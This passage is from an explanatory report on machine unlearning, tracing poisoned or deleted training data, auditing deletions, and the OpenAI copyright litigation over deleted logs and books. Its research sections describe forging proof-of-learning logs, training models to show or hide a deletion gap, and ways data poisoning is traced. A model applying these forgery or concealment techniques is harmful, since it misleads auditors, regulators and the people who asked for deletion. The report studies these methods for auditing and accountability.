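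|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the records | Check whether a record found elsewhere was in the training data | Whether a known or guessed record was there |
| Contributor identifiers | See who supplied the deleted records, and how many | Who took part |
| Compressed gradients | Score the deleted records against a wrong answer | Possibly labels and some content |
| A sealed copy | Run any test that was possible before deletion | Everything, if the seal fails |

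By comparing the stored hashes with the remaining records, an investigator could at least learn that 400 records were missing. If an archive or a contributor still had a copy of a deleted record, its hash could confirm that it was the same record, because even a tiny change to a file normally changes its hash. Without a copy, the stored hash is useless for tracing because it contains no information about how the record affected the model.

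Hashes are also less private than they look. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second could find the one that matches a hash within ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents anyone without the key from doing this.

A log of contributors would show that two accounts had supplied 400 records that no longer exist. That would justify looking at those accounts, but people delete data for many innocent reasons. Shan and colleagues note that such a log must be accurate and hard to tamper with before anyone can assign blame. The log itself can also be sensitive, since being listed in the log of a cancer study may reveal a person's diagnosis.

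Stored gradients are the closest substitute for deleted records in tracing. With the 64-number summaries that *UTrace* (2024) stores at each checkpoint, an investigator could score all 1,000 planted records, including the 400 deleted ones, and use a contributor log to connect the scores to accounts. The investigator could also sort stored gradients into clusters, as Poison Forensics does, but would need the records themselves for the next step, which is to unlearn a cluster and see whether the wrong answer disappears. Without that test of cause, the evidence would be only a resemblance between gradients, which can be weak evidence, as UTrace's results for planted images with correct labels showed.

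A full gradient can reveal a lot about the record it was computed from. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three diagnoses, and the record's label is the second. Part of the last layer's gradient is then 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the only negative number identifies the label. Compression mixes these numbers together, which makes them harder, but not necessarily impossible, to recover.

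Jia and colleagues apply the same idea to federated learning. Their server keeps intermediate models and the participants' updates from selected rounds, so it can trace a malicious participant without ever holding the training data. Storing every update takes much more space. One unlearning method in *MUBox* needed 428 gigabytes of saved parameter updates for CIFAR-10, whose images take up about 0.15 gigabytes.

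Sharded training needed only 0.22 gigabytes to store its separate models' checkpoints, which might also help with tracing. If only one of five models gives the reported wrong answer, the planted records were probably in its share of the data, even if the developer has since deleted them. An investigator who knew which contributors had supplied that share could narrow the search to them. However, the old checkpoint would still carry the influence of the deleted records, and sharded training is supposed to let a developer remove that influence. In the *MUBox* tests, splitting the data five ways also reduced the model's accuracy from 93 to 84 percent.

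A developer who only needs to repair the model could keep much less. Potion calculates each parameter's importance for the whole training set once, after which the developer can discard the training data. Later, one poisoned example might be enough to start a repair, but the stored numbers would not help trace the poisoning to its source. Because they are averages over all the records, they should reveal less about any one person than separate gradients would, although they carry no formal privacy guarantee.

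A sealed copy is an encrypted version of the data that the developer can open only under agreed conditions, for example with a key held by an outside party. It is the only one of the four options that would let an investigator run the full elimination procedure or retrain without a suspect's records. But the deleted records would still exist. The people who asked for deletion would have to trust the key holder, and a single theft of the data and the key would expose all of them.

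## Explaining and checking a model after unlearning

A developer that can't afford to retrain a model usually adjusts the existing one, which is called approximate unlearning. Planted behavior can survive the adjustment. An inside auditor may also be unable to explain the adjusted model from the remaining records, because ordinary training on those records would not have produced it. The person who asked for the deletion has no obvious way to check whether the developer carried it out.

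### Influence scores on an unlearned model

In the first section, a gradient-ascent step of size ⅓ against the record 10 took the toy model from 4 to the correct 2, but a step of size 1 took it to −2. No subset of the four records has a mean below 1, so an auditor who finds the model at −2 can't name any training records that would produce that value.

Influence functions still return scores for such a model. With three records left and a curvature of 1, the estimated shift in the model from removing a record is a third of that record's gradient. The table compares these estimates with the shifts that retraining would cause.

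| Record removed | Actual shift after retraining | Estimate with the model at 2 | Estimate with the model at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

At 2, the estimates are too small but have the right sign and order. At −2, the estimate for the record 1 has the wrong sign, and the record 2 appears to matter a lot when it actually makes no difference. The formula assumes that the pulls of all the records cancel out, as they do where the loss is lowest, but at −2 all three records pull the model upward. The model is at −2 because of the 10 and an oversized step, neither of which is in the remaining data.

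Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the standard derivation of influence functions works for a loss with many low points, provided the model is at the bottom of one of them. Models often miss this condition slightly even without unlearning, because developers stop training early. Koh and Liang still got meaningful results from influence functions on a network that had not finished converging, after adding damping.

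*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It found that influence functions for neural networks predict retraining poorly, but do predict how the model would change if it lost one record while its predictions otherwise stayed close to what they are now. This can be useful. For example, when the model is at −2, removing the record 1 would take away its upward pull and let the model drift lower, as the formula predicts. But this prediction doesn't explain why the model is at −2. None of these papers tested influence functions on a model after unlearning, so it is unclear how often errors this large would occur in practice.

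TracIn might do better if the developer logged the unlearning step and kept the forgotten record's gradient. The auditor could then count the step like any other, with a minus sign. For a new case with a true value of 1, the step of ⅓ gets a score of 6, but the loss on that case falls by 4. The step of 1 gets a score of 18, but the loss doesn't change, because the two predictions, 4 and −2, are equally far from 1.

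A developer could avoid the oversized step by estimating where retraining would lead. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, derive the approximate shift:

shift ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(forget set)

Here ρ is the share of the data to forget, H is the curvature of the loss on the retain set, and the last term is the average gradient on the forget set. In the toy model ρ is ¼, and the step size is the forgotten share divided by the retained share, ¼ ÷ ¾ = ⅓. The gradient for the record 10 is −6, so the shift is ⅓ × (−6) = −2, which is exactly right.

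In a real network, the curvature varies by direction. If it is 1 in one direction and 100 in another, the correct step in the second is a hundred times smaller for the same gradient. Gradient ascent uses the same step size in both directions, so that size can't be correct for both. This is why Wu and colleagues call gradient ascent a heuristic.

Exact unlearning avoids the difficulty because it produces an ordinary model trained on the retain set, so the auditor can examine it like any other. Approximate unlearning would nearly avoid it if it met the formal standard described in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), which requires the distribution of unlearned models to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from that of retrained models. The definition has the same form as differential privacy. Unlearning by gradient ascent is not guaranteed to meet this standard.

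### Measuring whether a model has forgotten

Wu and colleagues prove that when the forget set is a random sample, poor performance on the forgotten records isn't evidence of deletion. A model retrained without those records should then do as well on them, on average, as on any new data of the same kind. If an unlearned model does much worse, the unlearning has probably damaged it.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose comparing the model before and after unlearning. For an answer of T tokens, their main audit statistic is

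G = (1/T) Σₜ [log p_old(yₜ) − log p_new(yₜ)]

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and the unlearned model give to the t-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. If unlearning lowers the probability of every token in an answer from 0.5 to 0.005, the gap is log 100, or about 4.6. If it lowers them from 0.5 to 0.48, the gap is only 0.04. The auditability score is the probability that a random answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a random answer from the retain set. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

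Only someone with both models can calculate this gap, but anyone may be able to see the change that produces it. A method called DPO trains the model to reply that it doesn't know when asked about the forget set. When asked which awards a certain author had won, one model unlearned this way replied, "I'm not sure I can answer that." Another model, unlearned with GradDiff, answered a question about an author by repeating the word "Literature" 200 times. Someone who gets such an answer about one person, but normal answers about others, can guess that this person's data was in the training set and that someone asked for its removal.

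Tiwary and colleagues measure this leakage with an attacker who sees only the model's answers. The attacker looks for refusals and repetitive text, and compares answers about the forget set with answers to similar questions about people who were never in the data. Against a model retrained from scratch, the attacker did no better than chance.

They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses news and books. The table shows their verdicts for the largest TOFU forget set. The scores behind these verdicts match those of a model with 3 billion parameters.

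| Methods | Auditable | Hides the deletion | Forgets | Keeps other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, PDU, UNDIAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GradDiff, RMU, WGA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SimNPO | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| GradAscent, SatImp | No | Partly | No | No |
| CEU | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the methods met all four criteria, and only DPO kept the model's other abilities. The three methods that left no clear audit signal were also the ones that failed to make the model forget.

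These verdicts depend on the model and the settings. On the 8-billion-parameter model, SatImp had a perfect auditability score and kept nearly all of the model's other knowledge, but it hid the deletion much less well. CEU's forgetting score on that model was 0.94 for the smallest forget set, 0.02 for the middle one and 0.91 for the largest. Tiwary and colleagues had to stop both CEU and GradAscent early because longer runs ruined the model. Choosing a step size for the toy model posed the same problem on a much smaller scale.

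### A fix that keeps the original model

Their remedy works with any of the eleven methods and has two stages, GapWiden and GapVeil. GapWiden trains the unlearned model further, with a penalty whenever the gap for a forget-set answer is below 6. At a gap of 6, the average token has become about 400 times less likely. A second penalty keeps the gap for retained answers near zero. On TOFU they used this stage only for methods with an auditability score below 0.95, and on MUSE they used it for every method.

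GapVeil then controls what users see:

1. The original model, from before the unlearning, drafts an answer.
2. The system calculates the gap between the two models for this draft. If the gap is below a threshold, the user gets the draft.
3. Otherwise the original model tries again, up to three times, without the content words of the rejected drafts.
4. If every draft fails, the user gets the one with the smallest gap.

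The next table shows average scores (1 is best) for the eleven methods before and after the fix. The TOFU figures are for the largest forget set and the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Forgetting | Other abilities | Hiding the deletion | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.63 → 0.96 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 1.00 |
| MUSE, news | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.99 |
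| MUSE, books | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.99 |

On the news data, the system lost a third of its remaining ability to answer questions it should answer. According to Tiwary and colleagues, the filter rejects correct answers about retained material because the forget and retain sets are about the same size and share many names and phrases. Real deletion requests may cause the same problem, since a person who asks for deletion often appears in the same events as people who don't.

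The experiments also show the conflict between proof and secrecy, since GapWiden alone made the deletion easier to detect. Given one question from the forget set and one from outside it, an attacker could tell which was which 61 percent of the time after CEU, and 76 percent after CEU and GapWiden. For GradAscent, the figure rose from 60 to 80 percent. Across all the methods, GapVeil brought the attacker's success rate from 60–87 percent down to 61–65 percent.

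That is a clear improvement for the leakiest methods, but it falls short of the near-perfect secrecy the table suggests. The leakage score counts any result below chance as perfect protection, although an attacker who is usually wrong can reverse every guess. The figures of 61 to 65 percent account for such reversals.

### What the gap can prove

After GapWiden, a large gap is weak evidence of deletion because the developer has trained the model to produce it. The gap shows that the unlearned model now assigns low probability to certain answers, but the training would lower that probability whether or not it removed everything else the model had learned from the records.

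Ideal unlearning also doesn't always leave a gap. When the toy model unlearned the 2 after the 10, its value didn't change, so the gap for the 2 would be zero even though the deletion was perfect. If squared-error loss stands in for negative log-probability, the gap is the increase in loss. When the original model forgets the 10 correctly and moves to 2, the loss on that record rises from 18 to 32, a gap of 14. With the oversized step to −2, the gap is 54. In both cases the gap for the 10 is larger than the gap for any retained record, so the correct model and the one that overshot get the same perfect score.

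The developer also has some freedom in choosing the test. Tiwary and colleagues use four versions of the statistic and report the best one for each method. GradDiff scored a perfect 1 on three of them and 0 on the fourth, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. An outside body could choose the statistic in advance, but a developer could then train the model to score well on it.

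The more serious objection is that users still get answers from the original model, which learned from the deleted data. The unlearned model only filters out some of its drafts, so deleted data can reach the user if the filter misses something. In one of the paper's examples, the original model's answer is that an invented author's books are key resources in academic courses on health. After the fix, the system's answer is that her works are widely used as textbooks. The forgetting score counts how many content words of the correct answer reappear, so a paraphrase like this can pass.

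The fixed system replaced other rejected facts with invented ones. The original model said that an author's father was a nurse and his mother a civil engineer, while one version of the fixed system said they were an environmental scientist and a dietitian. A retrained model might also invent an answer, but someone who asked a company to delete true information about their family may not be satisfied with false information.

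The method also requires the developer to keep both models secret. Tiwary and colleagues warn that a thief with access to the weights could use the gap to extract the data people had asked to delete, and that the method would be dangerous for models with public weights.

Unlike ordinary unlearning, this design keeps the original model, so an auditor can reproduce an old failure. Explaining a new answer is harder, because the auditor would have to trace the draft through the original model, whose training records are partly gone, and then work out whether the filter had rejected earlier drafts and which words it had banned.

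### Weights and training logs as proof

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that an outsider can't verify a deletion by inspecting the finished model, because different data can produce the same weights. For example, a toy model whose only weight is the average of its training data would have a weight of 2 whether it was trained on 1, 2 and 3, on 1 and 3, or on 2 alone. Neither that weight nor its closeness to a retrained model's weight shows which records the developer used.

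A training log seems more promising. In a scheme called proof of learning, the developer saves each checkpoint and the batch of records used to reach the next one. A verifier repeats some of the training steps and checks that they produce the same checkpoints, apart from tiny differences caused by the hardware. If the deleted record appears in none of the batches, the developer seems to have trained without it.

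Thudi and colleagues show how a developer could forge such a log. Suppose one training step used the records 1 and 10, and the dataset also contains a 5 and a 6. Both pairs average 5.5, so they produce the same step in the toy model. Without changing the model, the developer can replace 1 and 10 with 5 and 6 in the log and claim that the model was never trained on the 10.

With real data an exact match is unlikely, but a close one may be enough. Thudi and colleagues prove that as batches get larger, a forger becomes almost certain to find a substitute within any given error, because the average gradients of large random batches are nearly the same. They tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Using batches of 1,000 images, they drew random substitute batches without the target image and kept the best batch. The resulting weights differed from the originals by about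 a millionth. When they could draw on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below one ten-thousandth.

Whether a verifier would accept these errors depends on the size of ordinary hardware differences. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured those differences for several kinds of network and found that they were often orders of magnitude smaller than the errors left by existing forgeries. A verifier who sets the threshold just above those differences would catch the forger. Perfect forgeries may exist in theory, but Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one made of valid records, such as images with permitted pixel values, is computationally infeasible even for simple models.

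A detailed log is therefore better evidence than the 2021 paper suggests, although better forgeries could change this. But it only helps a developer who has retrained the model, because approximate unlearning leaves no clean training run to log. The verifier also has to see the checkpoints and the retained records.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only which procedure it followed, and that the procedure must remove a record's influence. For example, a developer could use cryptography to show that a certified unlearning program ran on the right data. The (ε, δ) definition fits this approach because it describes the procedure rather than a particular set of weights.

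Auditors need to check a procedure's code as well as its description, because the program may do something else. Wu and colleagues tested a method that slightly alters training images and labels as a way to unlearn. In the method's public code, the label changes were so small that rounding removed them completely. The code also calculated the image changes on processed versions of the images but applied them to the originals. After Wu and colleagues corrected the image changes, the method still failed their test for direct deletion in all three runs.

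### How much a regulator should test

Unlearning costs a developer money and usually makes the model worse, so some developers will be tempted to do it badly. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats enforcement as a game between a developer and a regulator. The developer chooses how strictly to unlearn, measured by the ε of the formal definition, where a smaller ε means more thorough deletion. The regulator chooses the number of tests, m, and fines the developer if the model fails any of them.

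They assume that each test misses a violation with probability e^(−ε), so the chance of catching one is

1 − e^(−mε)

The loss in model quality is proportional to the square of the share of data to delete, divided by ε. If twice as many people ask for deletion, the loss is four times as large for the same ε.

This leads to the paper's most surprising result, that a regulator may do best to test less as deletion requests increase. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test. If the developer unlearns with ε = 0.1, the regulator does best to run about seven tests, which together catch the developer half the time. More requests make strict unlearning more expensive, so the developer might relax ε to 0.5. Each test is then more likely to succeed, and the regulator needs fewer than five to catch the developer 90 percent of the time. In simulations with this fine, testing began to decline once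 requests covered more than 4.5 percent of the data. When fines are low, the regulator should keep increasing its testing as requests rise.

The regulator saves money here because developers delete data less thoroughly, which is bad for the people who asked for deletion. Higher fines push developers toward stricter unlearning, but each further increase has less effect.

Lin and colleagues also find that a regulator does better overall by announcing the number of tests in advance, and in their simulations developers benefited too. But if the regulator cares enough about revenue from fines, net of testing costs, announcing leads to fewer tests and weaker unlearning. The paper's "win-win" is between the regulator and the developer. The people whose data is at stake are not players in the game, and their interests count only through the weight the regulator gives to compliance.

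The formula overstates the chance of catching a violation. At ε = 1, it gives a single test a 63 percent chance. The guarantee limits two kinds of error, as explained in the section on Rust and Søgaard's theorem, and Lin and colleagues use only one of the two limits. The other caps the chance of detection at about 14 percent for a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate. Weaker unlearning is easier to detect under both limits, so the surprising result may still hold, but a regulator shouldn't rely on the suggested numbers of tests.

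Under the model, honest developers would also often be fined. The simulations set the legal minimum at ε = 0.1, and by the same formula, a developer who meets it exactly would fail at least one of ten tests, and pay the fine, 63 percent of the time.

Repeated tests may add less than the formula implies, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats the tests as independent, and tests of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. They estimated the loss in model quality using a simple digit classifier with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training images, so the results are weak evidence of the scale of the problem for a large language model. They note that China reduced required audits in 2025 while some European countries increased theirs. This fits the theory, given the differences in fines and requests, but the two regions differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

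The regulator's level of access may matter more than the number of tests it runs. A regulator that can only query the system sees what Tiwary and colleagues' attacker sees, so a developer that hides deletions from attackers also hides them from the regulator. With GapVeil in place, even many queries might reveal little about whether the developer had honored a request. The regulator would have to inspect the system from inside to find out that the original model was still generating the answers.

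## The OpenAI copyright cases: deleted records, user privacy and evidence

Authors and newspapers began suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang are handling many of these cases together in New York. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts are in effect auditors who can ask a court for access, and they have argued with OpenAI for more than two years over what they can examine.

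*Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions*, by the newspapers' lawyers (Lieberman, Maisel and colleagues, 2026), names two main questions: how much of the publishers' work OpenAI used for training, and how often its models repeat that work to users. The first can be answered from the training data, but the second requires ChatGPT's logs, the saved records of what users typed and how the system replied. Most of the argument about privacy has concerned the logs, because they contain the conversations of people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

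Logs can show what a model does, but not why. If a log contains a paragraph from the *Times*, the model may have learned it in training, ChatGPT may have fetched the article from the web while answering, or the user may have pasted it in. Where the text came from could matter legally. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief that the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file in October 2026. In it, the foundation argues that training the models was likely fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely isn't.

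### The order to keep deleted conversations

According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the publishers wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT produces text that infringes their copyright, nearly copies their articles or replaces their reporting. OpenAI was still deleting some of these logs, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. OpenAI replied that it had no way to keep only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work.

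On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Users could therefore no longer count on deleted conversations being erased. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "fight any demand that compromises our users' privacy." Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains that Wang declined to change the order until she knew more about whether the deletions would bias the evidence. In October 2025, she approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted logs as of September 26, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

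The worry about bias was reasonable. Suppose one conversation in a million reproduces a news article. A random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples, and a sample of 120 million would contain about 120. The estimate from the smaller sample would have a standard error of about 22 percent, compared with 9 percent for the larger one, but it would still show roughly how common the copying is.

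Missing records can distort the evidence more than a small sample does. If 5 percent of the conversations disappeared at random, the smaller sample would lose about one of its 20 examples. But if people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were also the most likely to delete their chats, the sample could lose most of those examples. A larger sample of the surviving conversations would underrepresent those chats just as much.

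### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 120 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected, partly because of the technical work involved, and proposed 20 million. The publishers accepted this as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more. The sample covered consumer accounts but not business accounts.

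OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and offered to run search terms on it instead. That would have exposed far fewer conversations, but it would have let the company under examination run the search.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she said OpenAI hadn't explained how producing the logs would endanger users' privacy when a protective order also restricted their use. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) cited an article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymization. Ohm's concern applies well to conversations, because someone who describes an illness, a job and a small town may be recognizable without a name.

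Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He considered users' privacy interest weaker than in the wiretapping case OpenAI relied on, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of obtaining evidence.

By then OpenAI had already produced the sample, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on January 15, Wang said this came to more than a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable." A week later, about a week before fact-gathering ended, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. Lieberman and colleagues say that it still hid many of the publishers' names and web addresses, which are the obvious search terms. Names and addresses can identify a user, but a tool that removes them indiscriminately will also remove evidence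 about a newspaper.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. Such a filter can keep copied text out of the logs without reducing the model's ability to reproduce it. The publishers say the older collections also contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. An article that appears in them is therefore more likely to have come from training.

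Wang also found that OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that the objections and his answers had obstructed a fair examination, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases. She postponed a decision on sanctions.

### The July 2026 motion for sanctions

After Monaco testified again, the publishers filed a new motion on July 9, 2026. The table compares their main allegations with OpenAI's earlier explanations and with what Wang had found or ordered by then.

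| Subject | The publishers' allegation | OpenAI's explanation | Finding or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted logs | OpenAI destroyed billions of conversations, some after the May 2025 order, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them | It couldn't pick out the relevant conversations to preserve | Wang ordered preservation and in February 2026 called compliance an "ongoing issue" |
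| The 20 million sample | OpenAI deleted and replaced over a million of the chosen conversations, and replaced another 731,402 | It blamed a "processing error" for the second group | No finding of deliberate bias |
| Search tools | OpenAI could already search its training data and logs for the publishers' work when they sued, but hid this for two years | Its tools and analyses did not match what the publishers had asked for | No finding that OpenAI misled the court |

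The allegation about search tools rests largely on Monaco's second deposition. In September 2024, OpenAI had told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the training datasets efficiently. The publishers say Monaco's testimony contradicts this, but most of the relevant passages are blacked out in the public version of their motion, so outsiders can't check how closely the tools matched the searches the publishers wanted.

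The publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat "substantial and systematic" copying in the logs as an established fact. US rules allow a court to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. Without that intent, the court can do no more than is needed to repair the harm. A presumption could decide this part of the lawsuit without establishing how often ChatGPT actually copied articles.

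OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false," according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its formal answer in August, accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case." OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence, and defended its conduct as routine for a heavily contested case.

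The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion by early November 2026. It had not decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair use.

### The deleted books

The authors' part of the litigation involves deleted training data. In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis, or LibGen. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, about a year before the first lawsuits. *NYC judge*, an article by Annese in the New York *Daily News*, which is itself suing OpenAI, reported that the datasets are believed to have held more than 100,000 books. According to Wang, OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted.

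OpenAI did not present the deletion as a privacy measure. In March 2024, its lawyers wrote that the company had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them "due to their non-use." When the authors asked for details, OpenAI said lawyers had been involved in the decision and invoked attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. In June 2025, it replaced its earlier letters with versions that omitted "non-use." The next month, it told the authors it didn't believe there were any reasons for the deletion that it could disclose.

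On November 24, 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege and had to hand over its lawyers' communications about the deletion. She held that OpenAI had disclosed one reason for the deletion while withholding the others, and had kept changing its position. She also held that by denying willful infringement, OpenAI had made its good faith an issue that the authors were entitled to investigate. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful.

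Stein (2026) set her ruling aside on February 6 in *Opinion & Order*. He wrote that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so mentioning it could not waive the privilege. He called one of OpenAI's later statements "inartful" and its instruction to a witness not to answer a question "improper," but did not consider them serious enough to justify a waiver. He also distinguished denying willful infringement from claiming to have acted in good faith. OpenAI had promised not to argue at trial that it believed its conduct was legal.

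Both judges agreed that the authors hadn't shown that OpenAI used its lawyers' advice to commit or conceal a crime. But Stein ruled only on who could read the lawyers' messages, and didn't decide why OpenAI had deleted the books or whether it should have kept them. In July 2026, the authors were planning a separate motion about the destruction of book data.

OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say the recovered versions are incomplete. Finding a novel in this data is strong evidence that OpenAI had copied it, but OpenAI may also have trained on novels that are missing. A list of hashes from before the deletion would have helped to settle whether it did.

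Other records can fill part of the gap. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the LibGen deletion. She found that most of them weren't legal advice. Such messages might show who downloaded the books and what the company planned to do with them.

This may be nearly enough for a copying claim, because an author has to show that the company copied her book, not that the book changed a particular answer. Someone investigating why GPT-3 wrote a certain passage would still need the missing books, or saved gradients computed from them.

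### When keeping the data is also a risk

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup accepted training as fair use in June 2025 but faulted Anthropic for storing pirated books permanently in a general library. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, as O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World contrasted Alsup's criticism with Wang's view that the reasons for deleting Books1 and Books2 could be evidence of willful infringement. It concluded that developers can be faulted for keeping books or for deleting them.

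The blog's summary predates Stein's decision to set aside Wang's order, and it makes the two demands seem harder to reconcile than they are. US companies have to preserve evidence once they know, or should know, that it may be relevant to a lawsuit, so they don't have to keep every dataset forever. According to the blog, Alsup objected to a general library that the company could use for other purposes. A sealed copy reserved for legal disputes would be different, but it would still contain pirated books, and neither case establishes that a court would accept it. A developer would also have to consider European duties to erase personal data and to give regulators access.

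### Inspecting training data under supervision

If the data still exists, a court can let the other side examine it without making it public. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors asked for all of "English Colang," a dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only documents of at least 20,000 words. Those would have included most complete novels but could have left out short stories, excerpts and books stored as separate chapters.

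On January 27, 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset to the authors' lawyers. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that both sides had to file an updated security protocol under seal. The public therefore can't see who could open the data, where they could do so or what they could take away. OpenAI objected on grounds of burden and data security, not the privacy of the people in the data, though strict security would protect them too.

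At a September 2024 hearing in the New York case, OpenAI proposed what Wang called a "very, very tightly controlled environment." It was a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the training data on laptops OpenAI supplied. Neither of the law firms representing the *Times* and the *Daily News* had an office in the city, so their teams flew across the country. They stored at least some of their programs and search results on OpenAI's machines. The terms for copying material out of the room aren't public.

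The publishers, working on OpenAI's machines, reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results on one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the publishers had requested a change to the setup, which wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive the publishers were using incorrectly, and that no data was lost and they only had to run the searches again. An independent operator for the machines, or a backup under the publishers' control, would have made this dispute less likely.

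Auditors with access to a large collection of files may also fail to recognize what is in it. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million logs it had resisted producing had been available on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers accused OpenAI of either burying the dataset or not realizing it was there. Either way, the publishers had spent months asking for data that was already on a machine they could search. A labeled inventory of the datasets could have saved both sides a lot of work.

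Judges may also limit what developers must provide. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, according to Debevoise, a judge let the plaintiffs obtain additional datasets that Meta had used for fine-tuning, but found that producing the raw data would be too burdensome because of its size. Plaintiffs who receive only a processed version may be unable to tell what the developer removed.

The newspapers' filing describes text searches, not influence scores or retraining. Searches can identify an output's cause when the copying is word for word. If a long passage appears in both the training data and an old conversation log, the model very likely learned it in training, provided that the user didn't supply it and the conversation had no web access. But if ChatGPT repeated an article's mistaken claim in different words, finding the article in the training data would show only that it was a possible source.

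## European law on erasing training data and keeping it for inspection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives authorities a right to inspect the data used to train some AI systems. Neither law has a rule for cases where an authority asks for records that a developer has already erased at someone's request. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, notes that the two laws overlap, sometimes inconsistently, and differ in their basis, since the AI Act regulates product safety while the GDPR protects a fundamental right.

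### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the GDPR lets an organization keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, with some room for longer storage for research, statistics and public archives. It doesn't set a number of years. A developer that wants to keep records after training ends therefore has to name a purpose, such as investigating failures, and justify how long it needs them.

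Article 17 lets a person demand erasure if, for example, the organization no longer needs her data, or she withdraws her consent and there is no other legal basis for using it. But the organization can keep any data that EU or national law requires it to keep, or that it needs for a legal claim. There are also exceptions for public health and for research that erasure would seriously impair.

Erasing a stored file is simple. Lin and colleagues point out that a regulator can check it with a database query, but can't check unlearning that way.

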